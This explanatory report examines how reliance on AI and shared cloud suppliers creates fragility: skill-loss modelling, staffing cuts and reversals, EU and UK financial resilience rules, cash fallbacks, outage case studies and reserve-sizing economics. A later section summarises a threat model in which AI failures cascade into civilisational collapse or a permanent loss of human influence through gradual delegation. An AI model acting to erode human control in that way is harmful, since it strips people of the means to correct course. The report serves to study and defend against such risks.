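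Airlines have tried something like Bainbridge's remedy. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites guidance from the US aviation regulator that recommends more flying by hand when the workload is low. According to the studies it summarises, pilots could still make most of the hand movements they needed, but many lost track of what the aircraft was doing.

### The enrichment-paradox model

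Park and colleagues tried to model this concern mathematically. Their results come from a simulation with invented workers, and no one has observed the collapse it predicts. The name comes from the paradox of enrichment in ecology, where improving the food supply can destabilise a population of predators and prey.

The model has three main quantities, each between 0 and 1. *H* is human skill, *D* is the share of work that people hand to AI, and *K* is the AI's ability. Skill changes over time according to this equation:

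d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The first half represents learning. People learn only from the share of work they still do, 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already have some skill and more slowly as they approach the maximum. The constant *α* sets the pace of learning, and *ε*, which is 0.01, lets someone with no skill begin to learn. The second half represents forgetting, which has a rate constant *β* and increases with the share of work handed over, *D*.

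If people learn ten times as fast as they forget (*α* = 10*β*) and always hand over the same share of their work, the equation implies that their skill settles at the level where learning equals forgetting. That level is 0.90 if AI does half the work, 0.61 at 80%, 0.15 at 90%, and 0.01 at 95%. As AI's share rises, the level falls slowly over a wide range and then steeply, because a person who does very little of the work both learns less and forgets more.

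The second equation lets people choose how much to hand over:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first half of the delegation equation, people delegate more whenever the AI is better than they are. The second half adds social pressure, so people also delegate more when average delegation, *D̄*, is higher. The two equations form a loop in which delegating lowers skill and lower skill makes delegating more attractive.

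Park and colleagues then simulated 100 workers for 200 steps and ran each case 50 times. Average skill stayed above 0.80 as long as the AI's ability was below 0.80. Skill fell to 0.59 when the AI's ability was 0.85, and to 0.16 when it was 0.90. It fell most steeply at an AI ability of about 0.85, though this point moved between 0.82 and 0.92 when they changed the assumptions. They estimate, by dividing AI test scores by expert scores, that GPT-4 had reached 0.86 in March 2023.

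The simulations also made the AI unavailable at random. With an AI ability of 0.90 and no failures, skill settled at 0.127. It was 0.16 when the AI was down 5% of the time and 0.346 at 25%, 2.7 times the level with no failures. Each failure forces people to practice by doing the work themselves. Scheduled practice had a similar effect. In simulations with 5% downtime, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks unaided raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305, and requiring two-fifths raised it to 0.528.

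These gains start from a very low base. Even with the AI down for a quarter of the time, the simulated workers kept only about a third of full skill. Real outages are also much rarer. If Claude's larger incidents had continued all year at their summer 2026 rate, they would have taken up about 1% of the year, which would make almost no difference to skill in this model. Deliberate practice could make a difference, though it takes working time, as discussed in a later section.

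The support agents are the clearest evidence against the model. Its first equation assumes that people learn only from work they do without AI, so the model cannot account for workers who learn from the AI's suggestions.

The calibration is also weak. Park and colleagues estimated a forgetting rate of 2% a week from the fall in the Polish doctors' results, using a formula that leaves out practice. But those doctors did 648 of the 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without AI. Under the model, that much practice should have protected them, so either they forgot much faster than the formula implies or something else lowered their results. The researchers also fitted the model to maths scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a stand-in for delegation, and acknowledge that this cannot establish a cause.

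Park and colleagues' most alarming claim is that a society that hands over a skill for a decade might need centuries to recover it. That estimate depends on *ε* being small. Apprentices also start with almost no skill, yet they learn a trade in a few years because someone skilled teaches them. Recovery would take centuries only if the teachers, training courses and written instructions had all disappeared too. Park and colleagues recommend protecting those institutions for a similar reason, and they call the threshold a hypothesis that long studies have yet to test.

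The model is most useful as a warning that skill may fall off steeply as automation increases. If it does, a company that tests its staff once, finds them competent and then automates a little more could be surprised by how much skill they lose.

### Headcount

In all these studies, people were still available to do the work after they lost the AI. A company that has cut its staff has a simpler and usually bigger problem, because it may not have enough people to do the work at all.

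Suppose a help desk needs 100 agents to answer its customers without AI. If AI makes each agent 14% more productive, 88 can do the work. When the AI fails, they can handle 88% of the usual load, and an extra hour on each eight-hour shift covers nearly all the rest. Suppose instead that a chatbot answers two-thirds of the questions and the company keeps 34 agents. During an outage they can handle only 34% of the load, and overtime can't make up the difference.

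Lost skill matters less in this example. If the company kept all 100 agents but each had become a fifth slower, it could still handle 80% of the load.

| Staff kept | Each agent's unaided speed | Load handled in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Unchanged | 100% |
| 100 | One-fifth slower | 80% |
| 88 | Unchanged | 88% |
| 34 | Unchanged | 34% |
| 34 | One-fifth slower | 27% |

Hiring takes far longer than most outages last. The support company's new agents, working without AI, solved about two problems an hour at first and took eight to ten months to reach 2.5. So a recruit can be useful fairly soon, but only after the company has found, hired and trained one. State unemployment offices had the same difficulty in 2020, when adding trained officials was harder than adding servers.

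Some companies have already reversed cuts they made because of AI. In early 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that an AI assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer-service chats and doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it was recruiting people again. It planned to have them work remotely and on demand.

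Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced call volumes. The Finance Sector Union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer the phones. The bank apologised and reversed the decision in August.

Neither company was dealing with an outage, and both had time to change their minds. The bank did so within weeks, before it had lost most of the people concerned. A company whose AI stops suddenly can call only on people who already have a contract, a login and some knowledge of its current products. The bank's team leaders met those conditions. Staff who move to other work after their old jobs are automated can meet them too, for as long as they remember the job, so reassigning people preserves some of the reserve that dismissing them would remove.

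## Laws that require a fallback

Klarna could decide how many support staff to keep, but as a licensed bank it has less freedom over the computers behind its payments. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks to maintain spare computing capacity and a plan for leaving each important supplier. Britain has similar rules for financial firms. In Sweden and Norway, where payments had moved almost entirely to shared digital systems, the authorities have tried to preserve ways of paying that still work when those systems fail.

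### What financial firms must keep and test

Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, has described how one financial firm's outage can quickly become a problem for others. A firm whose systems are down may be unable to post collateral or may miss a margin call, a demand for money to cover possible losses on a trade. Worried customers may then withdraw funds. A bank that counts only its own losses will spend too little on backup, as the South Korean agency did before a fire that mostly harmed other people.

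The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers banks, insurers, investment firms and crypto companies, among others. Any outside company that provides them with cloud computing, software, data analysis or networks counts as a technology supplier under the law, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* An AI system that supports a financial service falls under the same rules, so a bank that uses a chatbot maker's model for an important task has the same duties for that contract as for its cloud contract.

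DORA requires all but the smallest firms to maintain redundant computing capacity that is "adequate" for their business, without giving a figure. They must be able to restore backups on systems separate from the originals. The Daejeon centre kept the data and backups for 237 systems in one room, which this rule would have prohibited. At least once a year, firms must test their continuity plans, including a switch to the spare capacity. Supervisors also select the more important firms, which must undergo a simulated cyberattack on their live systems at least every three years.

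The firm must have, and test, an exit plan for every supplier that supports a critical or important function. The plan must identify an alternative supplier or a way to bring the work in-house, and explain how the firm would recover its data and move it safely. The firm's contract must also oblige the supplier to continue the service during a transition period. That clause helps in a dispute or an orderly closure, but it would have done little for a customer of Amazon's Bahrain region in April 2026, when Amazon had no working service there to continue.

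British rules require a firm to list its important business services to customers, such as letting people make payments, and to set an impact tolerance for each, meaning the longest disruption or the greatest harm it will accept. The firm must then show that it can stay within those limits in "severe but plausible" scenarios. Its exit plans must cover both a planned exit from a supplier and a stressed exit, in which the supplier has failed or gone bankrupt.

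These rules make firms find out whether their fallback works before they need it, but neither set requires a second supplier. A bank can meet the duty to keep spare capacity by renting it in another zone or region of the same cloud, and DORA lets each firm decide whether to spread its systems over several suppliers. That is defensible because a second supplier is expensive. Engineers have to keep two versions of each system working, and the firm has to give up features that only one cloud offers. Form3, which processes payments for banks, already runs across several clouds at once, according to Wraight (2026), in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*.

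### Direct supervision of suppliers

A bank has little power to inspect a supplier like Amazon, so the EU and Britain have begun to supervise the largest suppliers directly.

The three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets designate critical technology suppliers to financial firms. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), they first used registers in which firms list all their technology contracts to find suppliers that many firms shared. They then judged each supplier by how much damage its failure would do, how important its customers were, how much those customers relied on it for critical functions, and how easily they could replace it.

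In Britain the Treasury makes the designations and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority share the supervision.

| | EU | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Designated suppliers | 19 in November 2025 | 4 in July 2026, 5 more in November 2026 |
| Examples | Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Orange, Tata Consultancy Services | Amazon, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, then BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge, Form3 |
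| Supervisors' main tools | Audits, incident reports, on-site inspections, recommendations | Scenario tests, incident reports, annual self-assessments, reviews by outside experts |
| Companies that mainly develop AI models | None | None |

The cloud companies on both lists also sell AI models, so supervision may reach some AI services indirectly. In Britain, it applies only to the systemic services that a supplier provides to the financial sector, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, so a cloud company's AI models would be covered only if they counted as one of those services. OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee called for the major AI and cloud providers to be designated by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List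 of First Critical Third Parties*. By mid-November the Treasury had designated the cloud providers but not the AI providers.

The gap may matter less than it seems, because the Bank of England also expects resilience from important suppliers that the Treasury has not designated. UK Finance, the banking trade body, reports this and adds that the Bank's committee counts frontier AI providers among the suppliers whose failure could disrupt several firms at once. But an expectation is weaker than the power to demand test results, which designation would give regulators. Designation would also let them ask an AI developer which data centres serve its British customers and who else rents those centres. Customers could not find this out after the chatbot outages of September 2026.

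Supervision costs little compared with the systems it covers. The EU planned to begin with about 30 supervisors, or three for every two suppliers, according to PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, and it charges the suppliers for the cost of supervision. The British regulators are still deciding how to recover their costs and have asked for views by 19 January 2027 (Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026)). I doubt that so few people can find a fault like the one in Amazon's address software, which Amazon's own engineers had missed. They can more realistically check whether a supplier has rehearsed its recovery. Amazon had no established procedure for the collapse that followed that fault.

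### Sorting AI uses by how replaceable they are

Firms still have to decide which of their AI tools need a fallback. *The AI Resilience Gap* proposes that they sort each use by criticality, meaning how much an important service depends on the tool, and by substitutability, which has three levels. A tool is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model in reasonable time, degradable if the service could revert to a slower method such as staff or a fixed set of rules, and irreducible if neither would work.

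| Tier | Importance | Replaceability | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit, and try to make the tool replaceable |
| 2 | High | Substitutable or degradable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Watch that it does not spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring |

The paper's invented examples show how a tool can change tier without itself changing. A customer-service chatbot belongs in tier 2 as long as the firm keeps a contact centre that could take all the calls. If the firm then cuts the centre's staff to save money, as with the help desk that kept 34 agents out of 100, the chatbot moves towards tier 1. In another example, a bank replaces its rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model. If it deletes the rules, it has nothing to go back to.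 Keeping a maintained copy would move the model to tier 2 at modest cost.

The most useful part of the paper is its standard for fallbacks, under which "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Staff count as a fallback only if the firm still employs enough of them, they can still do the work without AI, and they practise it often enough. Many firms would fail that test. Among firms that answered a detailed 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their AI systems (DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?*, 2026).

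The paper also identifies a weakness in time-based limits. A credit-scoring model may keep answering every request promptly while its judgements get worse, perhaps because the bank has started lending to a new kind of customer. This would never breach an impact tolerance of, say, four hours offline. The paper proposes setting a limit for errors as well, checking the model regularly against cases with known answers, and switching to the fallback when it makes too many mistakes. This is harder when someone else owns the model and may update it without notice.

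This is one Oxford researcher's proposal and has not yet been tried in a real firm. The sorting also depends on the firm's own judgement of what it could replace, and a manager who has just cut the contact centre has a reason to be optimistic about what the remaining staff can handle.

### When every firm has the same plan

Regulators have become more worried about firms choosing the same suppliers. In the 2026 British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35%. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of reported cloud and computing relationships. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that the top three accounted for 73% of cloud providers and 44% of model providers. The two surveys had different respondents,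 so the increases are uncertain, but both clearly show concentration among a few suppliers.

Only 24% of the firms surveyed claimed a deep understanding of their outside AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

The European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system as a whole, published a study by its scientific advisers in December 2025. ESRB (2025) treats concentration among AI suppliers and the use of similar models as separate dangers. Concentration can cause a shared outage, while similar models can lead firms to make the same mistake or sell the same assets at the same time. The advisers analyse both as externalities, costs that a firm imposes on others and so leaves out of its own decisions.

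European Central Bank research found that institutions can share these risks even when they use the same technology for different tasks (EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026)). The Bank of England's committee has considered how AI agents at different institutions might amplify market swings and cash shortages by reacting to similar information (Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026)). That risk is mostly in the future, since only 2% of firms in the British survey had given agents broad autonomy, and at most 9% expected to let them carry out trades or other sensitive actions within a year.

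A backup supplier does not protect against similar behaviour, and it may protect poorly against a shared outage. Suppose 100 equal banks buy computing from three suppliers, with 50 at the first, 30 at the second and 20 at the third. Each supplier has spare capacity equal to 20% of its load, and every bank has an exit plan that names one of the other two suppliers. One bank testing its plan could move successfully. But if the first supplier failed, its 50 banks would need to move and the other two suppliers would have room for only ten, so 40 of the plans would fail even though all 50 would have passed an inspection.

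In reality, banks are a small part of a big cloud provider's business, so a provider could probably find ordinary servers for many of them, as one did for Zoom. The example is more realistic for AI processors, which have little spare capacity at busy times. Reserved capacity would help the banks that paid for it. A fallback inside each bank would also help, because 50 contact centres can all go back to answering the phone on the same morning without competing for the same capacity.

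The strongest sanction in DORA has the same flaw. If a critical supplier ignores the supervisors' recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, require financial firms to suspend their use of it. All its customers would then have to use their exit plans at the same time, and a supplier that knows this has less reason to fear the sanction.

So the objection that rules written for firms overlook shared failures is only partly right about finance. The EU's registers reveal the shared dependencies, and supervision of suppliers can reduce the chance that one fails. But there is no check on whether the banks' exit plans could all be carried out at once. Supervisors with access to the registers could count how many banks have named the same alternative, and ask that supplier how many it could take in a day. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI is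 deepening the links between firms through common technologies and providers, which makes this check more urgent.

### Cash in Sweden and Norway

Bank customers can fall back on cash, but only if they carry it and shops accept it. In surveys by the Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, the share of people who had paid for their latest purchase in cash fell from 39% in 2010 to 8% in 2022. Norway's central bank has estimated that cash makes up about 3% of payments in shops. Almost all other payments go through cards and phone apps, which depend on working networks and a few central systems.

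Norwegian consumers had long had a right to pay in cash, but many businesses ignored it. Since 1 October 2024 a clearer law has required businesses that sell to consumers on their premises to accept cash for purchases of up to 20,000 kroner (a little under $2,000). It exempts vending machines and unstaffed shops, and the consumer authority can fine businesses that refuse. The government justified the law by saying that several hundred thousand Norwegians struggle with digital services and that the country needs a way to pay if those services fail. The justice minister, Emilie Enger Mehl, argued that cash would be no use in an emergency if nobody used or accepted it beforehand. Bainbridge made the same point about operators who never run the plant by hand.

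Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to provide places to withdraw cash, so that all but 0.3% of the population live within 25 kilometres of one. But shops could still refuse cash by putting up a sign, and in 2025 the Riksbank was calling for a law requiring sellers of essential goods to accept it.

The Riksbank also negotiated a digital fallback. In 2025 it agreed with banks, card companies and others in the payments industry that by 1 July 2026 people should be able to buy food, medicine and fuel with a physical card and PIN even if data connections are down for up to seven days. The card's chip can check the PIN without contacting the bank, and the terminal stores the payment and sends it once the connection returns. Until then nobody can check the customer's balance, so someone has to bear the loss if the account is empty. Limiting the scheme to essential goods keeps that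 loss small. A shop can test its own part by unplugging its data line and taking a payment.

Neither method covers every failure. Offline cards still need a terminal with power, while cash works in a blackout if staff can add up the bill. Cash is also slow and costly to handle because shops have to count it, guard it and take it to a bank, and much of this cost stays the same however few customers pay that way. Under the Norwegian law, shopkeepers pay for this backup, although everyone benefits from it.

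The duty to accept cash applies to each shop, but a card network failure would affect all of them. If a shop normally takes 8% of its sales in cash, its cash sales would have to rise about twelvefold to replace its card sales. Most customers would not have enough cash on them, and cash machines may depend on the same networks as the cards, which would leave only the notes people already have. The Swedish government's 2024 crisis brochure advises households to keep enough cash for at least a week, but no law requires it. Unlike banks carrying out their exit plans, households that already hold cash would not be competing with one another.

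Cash can also fail as a fallback when tills stop working. In July 2021 a ransomware attack on Kaseya, an American software company, reached a supplier that managed the tills of Coop, a Swedish supermarket chain. Most of Coop's roughly 800 shops had to close, some for several days. Even customers with cash could not buy food, because the staff had no working tills. To keep selling, Coop would have needed tills that worked without the supplier's software, or a price list and a cash box.

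## What the cases share and where they differ

Coop's shops still had food, staff and customers, but most of them closed when an attack disabled their tills, which depended on one supplier. The table compares that attack with the main cases from 2001 to 2026. In some cases, users shared something other than a cloud service. Waymo's cars shared a few dozen remote staff, and commuters to Lower Manhattan shared railway lines, bridges and tunnels.

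| Case | What users had pooled | What struck | Did demand rise for everyone at once? | Was the pool damaged? | Fallback that remained | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower Manhattan, 2001 | Rail lines, bridges, tunnels | Terrorist attack | Yes | Yes | Boats | 9–10 hours to move the crowd |
| Folding@home, 2020 | Volunteers' home computers | Pandemic | No, most home graphics chips were idle | No | Supercomputers, commercial clouds | Nothing failed |
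| Video calls, 2020 | Cloud servers | Lockdowns | Yes for calls, no for travel firms | No | Other regions, lower picture quality | About a month of rationing in some regions |
| US unemployment offices, 2020 | Very little, as each state had its own staff | Mass layoffs | Yes, nearly thirtyfold | No | Paper forms, phone calls | Weeks or months for many applicants |
| Coop, 2021 | Management of the tills | Ransomware | No | Yes | None in most shops | Up to several days |
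| Daejeon, September 2025 | Ministries' servers | Battery fire | No | Yes | Plastic identity cards, private messaging apps | 95 days |
| Amazon, October 2025 | One region's database and server-management software | Software fault | No | Software only | Servers already running, copies in other regions | 14.5 hours |
| Waymo, December 2025 | About 70 remote staff | Power cut | Yes, for 829 cars | Partly, as depots lost power | Firefighters, police, tow trucks | Next day, where power was back |
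| Amazon, March 2026 | Servers in the UAE and Bahrain | Drones | No, but displaced customers crowded the remaining zones | Yes | Copies in other regions | Days for prepared customers; UAE region still impaired in mid-November |
| Chatbots, September 2026 | Each company's models, probably also a Memphis site | Data centre outage, routing error | Unclear, some users switched | Yes | Other models | ChatGPT 34 min or 2 h 12 min (OpenAI gave two accounts); Claude 2 h 53 min; Grok 3 h 37 min |

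### When pooling helped and when it hurt

Pooling helped when the shock left the shared service intact and other customers needed less or could wait. In 2020, Zoom's suppliers had undamaged data centres, travel-company customers that were cutting back, and background work they could postpone.

The Gulf strikes count on both sides because Amazon's regional and worldwide networks are both pools. Drones wrecked the regional pool, but the strikes were a local event for the worldwide one. Most customers restarted elsewhere by restoring backups or copying out data they could still reach, according to an AWS notice reproduced in StatusGator's *Amazon Web Services Region Availability*. Careem was fully running again by Tuesday 3 March, two days after the first strike (Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*). That same day, Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers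 in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that AWS expected a prolonged recovery for the damaged sites. A prepared customer can therefore recover much faster than its supplier.

Pooling hurt when one event could affect the whole pool or raised every user's need at once, and when the owner had saved money by cutting back on the reserve. In Daejeon, one fire stopped 709 systems, and the government had still not finished the backup centre after 17 years. At Waymo, hundreds of cars needed help on the same evening.

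Recovery times in the table range from about half an hour to more than eight months. The number of users in the pool explains little of this variation, and what had to be replaced explains more. Service came back within hours when the machines survived, as in October 2025, but took months when a fire or a drone had destroyed equipment and data. Shortages of trained people were also slow to fix, as in the unemployment offices. Most AI service failures so far have left the machines intact.

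### Cases that do not fit

Of these cases, the unemployment offices least support the argument for separate reserves. The states had pooled almost nothing and no disaster had damaged their offices, yet they did worse than the cloud companies. Each state had its own small reserve, and the same surge exhausted all of them. Pooling claims staff nationally would not have increased their total number. It might have helped the worst-hit states a little, but only if officials could process claims under another state's rules.

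Nearly every user of Zoom and Teams needed more video-call capacity at the same time, which is when a pool should do badly. The services held up because each was a small part of a much larger pool and because the companies could reduce the resources each call used. The risk therefore depends on how correlated demand is across all the supplier's customers. A service that makes up most of its supplier's load would not have this protection.

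The October 2025 outage began without a surge in demand, and no buildings were damaged. All the zones in Amazon's region depended on one database, so counting buildings or spare servers would not have revealed the weak point.

The successful distributed reserves also relied on fewer owners than their reputation suggests. Three fleets carried roughly half or more of the people who left Manhattan by water, and graphics chips did nearly all of Folding@home's computing. Many small owners added flexibility, but most of the capacity came from a minority with large boats or powerful machines. Such a reserve could lose much of its capacity while the number of owners hardly changed.

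The chatbot outages fit the pattern least well. Chatbots from three rival companies failed within hours of each other, and the most likely explanation is a shared data centre and a coincidence. Having separate suppliers made a joint failure less likely but not impossible.

### What the record leaves out

Ten well-documented cases cannot show how often pools fail, because crises that are handled well rarely attract a reporter or an investigation. Data centres in the same zone take over from one another "seamlessly every day", a business-school academic told Fortune after the Gulf strikes, though he added that losing several at once could leave too little capacity for all the work. AWS does not have to publish a summary of a minor failure, so a fault that a standby server covers may leave no public record.

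The selection of cases makes shared services look worse than they are. It also makes separate systems look better than they are, because it leaves out the failures of small owners. A clinic whose only server dies on a Saturday seldom makes the news. Some of the bias favors shared services. Most accounts of the cloud's performance in 2020 come from companies that sell cloud services, and nobody has counted the customers who asked for capacity that spring and gave up.

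People also remember distributed reserves mainly when they work. The boats of 2001 became famous, but there is no comparable record of emergencies in which neighbours had nothing useful to lend. A fair comparison would need logs of outages and near misses from both kinds of system, for the same functions and years.

### A surge and a loss on the same day

Most of the cases involve either a general rise in demand or damage to the pool. Lower Manhattan had both, and relief came from boats, which the attack had not damaged. The San Francisco blackout had both on a small scale. No cloud or AI service in the table has faced a general surge in demand while much of its capacity was gone.

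The opening example shows why that combination matters. In its safest arrangement, 100 organisations share 1,699 units of capacity. If those units are split equally among three buildings, a fire in one leaves 1,133, which is practically always enough for an ordinary day's average demand of 1,000. If a crisis instead raises average demand to 1,300 and makes the organisations' needs move together (a correlation of 0.5), the intact pool runs short 3% of the time. If the fire and the crisis happen together, the pool runs short 78% of the time and leaves on average about 194 units of demand, or 15%, unmet.

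With 100 separate server rooms, the same fire would disable one organisation. During the surge, all 100 together would leave about 26 units of demand unmet, far fewer than the pool. But an earthquake that destroyed a third of the server rooms would leave about 440 units unmet, more than twice as many as a pool that lost a third of its capacity. Most of the surviving organisations would carry on almost normally, while the other third would have no capacity. The pool could spread the shortage or serve the hospitals first.

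Separate holdings therefore protect better against an accident that affects one building, while a large pool protects better against a disaster that affects a whole city, if the pool extends beyond the city and the network still works. A software fault that reaches every building at once is worse for a pool than either of these events.

### From outage to catastrophe

None of this explains how an outage could become a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It is a conceptual analysis of how AI could contribute to human extinction or permanent collapse, and it does not estimate probabilities.

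A common-mode failure comes from a fault that several services share, whereas in a cascade one service's failure brings down another. The two can happen together, but simultaneous failures are not necessarily a cascade. The difference affects the defence, because a barrier between two services can stop a cascade but does nothing about a fault that both already contain.

In their account, the consequences depend on which functions fail, for how long, and what alternatives people have. Duration alone is a poor measure of harm. A 40-minute delay is a nuisance to someone using a chatbot but can be fatal to someone waiting for an ambulance. Coop's shops were closed for longer than any of the chatbots were down, but its customers could presumably buy food from another chain.

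For an outage to grow into a catastrophe, Sienicki and Sienicki describe a typical sequence, though some stages may be missing or overlap:

1. A local failure spreads through services that depend on one another.
2. The later failures make the first one harder to repair. If telephones fail, for example, repair crews cannot organise the work that would restore the telephones.
3. Governments, companies and emergency services lose the ability to act together, even if they still have equipment and experts.
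4. The damage reaches the scale of a civilisation, and survivors cannot preserve or rebuild enough of what they had.

As with failover between cloud services, backups can interrupt this sequence only if they do not share the cause of the original failure.

They define three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Let *C* be an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of a civilisation, and let *Q* be the chance that humanity avoids all three outcomes if *C* happens. Then:

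P(permanent outcome) = P(*C*) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent outcome without *C*)

This is an accounting identity, stated without numerical estimates, but it shows how limited the evidence from outages is. Outages can show how a catastrophe might begin, but none has come near *C*, so they provide no information about *Q*.

### What the AI safety reports concluded

An expert review that governments commissioned after their 2023 AI safety summit has covered the same concern in every edition. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a section on market concentration and single points of failure. The full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), kept the section and defines a single point of failure as a part whose failure disrupts the whole system.

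The 2025 edition warns that finance, health care and other critical sectors are coming to rely on the same few models, so a bug, bias or security hole in one model could cause failures in several sectors at once. It lists technical standards, audits and reporting rules as possible protections, at considerable cost. It also reports that researchers had no established method for modelling the effects of such a failure, so nobody could predict with much confidence how far one would spread.

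*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and has no separate section on this. It kept the concern under one heading in a chapter on why AI risks are hard to manage, where Bengio and colleagues wrote that wider adoption had expanded the potential points of failure. The topic lost prominence, but they did not judge the problem to be smaller.

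They also argued that models from different companies may process information in similar ways and so share vulnerabilities, which weakens the case for a backup model from a rival company. A bank that switches models during an outage gets a working service, but the second model may make the same kinds of mistakes as the first.

There is still no method for predicting such failures. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI in critical infrastructure, lists as open questions how a failure in one sector, such as energy, spreads to others, and why some cascades stop while others grow.

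### Which conditions the cases have met

The early conditions for a catastrophe have already occurred. The incidents in Daejeon, in Northern Virginia and at Cloudflare each had a single cause that disabled many organisations at once. Failures have also spread from one service to another. Most spread only within computing, as when the DynamoDB fault stopped new servers from starting. A few spread further, as when San Francisco's power cut stalled robotaxis, which then obstructed emergency crews.

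Failures have also slowed their own repair, though only for a while. In October 2025 the fault also broke some of the internal tools that Amazon's engineers needed, and temporary fixes restored them by 1:15 am, according to AWS. Waymo's hotline for getting its cars moved filled up with calls about them. In both cases people outside the failed system could still act, but they might not be able to if engineers came to depend on an AI model to repair the cloud it runs on.

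The later conditions are absent from these cases. No case involved a lasting breakdown of coordination. New York's boat crews organised themselves, South Korean officials moved to private messaging apps, and San Francisco's mayor could phone Waymo's chief executive. No outage stopped several essential functions across many countries for more than a few hours. The three chatbots were down together for either 34 or 93 minutes, depending on which of OpenAI's two accounts of ChatGPT's recovery is right. Both durations are too short to show whether the chatbots' business customers still had enough staff to do the work by hand.

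South Korean officials permanently lost the files that burned with the G-Drive. AWS could not restart several sites in Bahrain or one in the UAE, according to Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026). But Amazon reported that many of its Bahrain customers were already working from other regions, and it still has the money and engineers to build elsewhere. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failing to recover by some date does not prove that recovery is impossible. None of the cases shows a permanent collapse, even of one sector in one country.

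The cases also barely test the main concern of the AI safety reports, which is that a widely used model could give everyone the same wrong answers. They began instead with fire, drones, faulty software, a power cut, a cyberattack or a jump in demand. A shared error in judgement is harder to notice than an outage, so it could last much longer while the fallback sat unused.

Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a slower route that needs no disaster. Organisations hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, until people keep their formal authority but no longer have the means to change course. The loss is permanent only if nobody can restore those means. Klarna and Commonwealth Bank give a little evidence that this can be done, since both went back to using more people after AI had replaced some of their work. But both did so within about a year and a half, while plenty of people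 still knew how to do the job.

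## How much spare capacity to keep

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank learned how many people they needed by cutting too many and then reversing the decision. A company rarely has time for this during an outage, so it has to choose its reserve beforehand. The newsboy problem, which Eppen used to study pooling, can also be used to calculate how large the reserve should be.

### The newsvendor rule

A spare server costs the same each year whether or not anyone needs it. Let *c* be that yearly cost, *L* the loss that the server prevents in a year when the company needs it, and *p* the chance of such a year. The server is worth having if *pL* is greater than *c*, or if *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. A company is less likely to need its fortieth spare server than its first, so *p* falls as the reserve grows. The company should stop adding servers when *p* reaches *c*/*L*. If a spare server costs $100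 a year and being one server short costs $2,000, it should stop when the chance of needing the last server is 5% a year, or about once in 20 years. The economist Francis Edgeworth used similar reasoning in 1888 to work out how much cash a bank should hold against withdrawals.

The table applies the rule to an invented company with a 40% chance each year of needing more than 10 spare servers. Each additional 10 spare servers halves the chance that it will run short.

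| Spare servers | Chance of needing more | Cost of reserve | Average loss from shortages | Total cost | Cost to a company that bears a quarter of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | $1,000 | $11,500 | $12,500 | $3,900 |
| 20 | 20% | $2,000 | $5,800 | $7,800 | $3,400 |
| 30 | 10% | $3,000 | $2,900 | $5,900 | $3,700 |
| 40 | 5% | $4,000 | $1,400 | $5,400 | $4,400 |
| 50 | 2.5% | $5,000 | $700 | $5,700 | $5,200 |

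The total cost is lowest with 40 spare servers. But when a company's service fails, much of the loss usually falls on its customers and the people who depend on them. A company that bears only a quarter of the loss saves $500 per server instead of $2,000, so it stops at 20% and keeps 20 servers. Compared with keeping 40, this saves the company about $900 a year and costs everyone else about $3,200. This externality leads companies to hold too little reserve even when they calculate correctly. The auditor's figures after the Daejeon fire imply that the agency's own accounts showed only about 30% of the damage, close to the quarter assumed here.

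A government could correct this by making the company liable for the whole loss, requiring 40 servers, or paying three-quarters of the cost of each spare server. With the subsidy, the company would weigh $25 for each spare server against a $500 loss if it were needed and missing, so it would stop adding servers when the chance of needing the next one fell to 5%.

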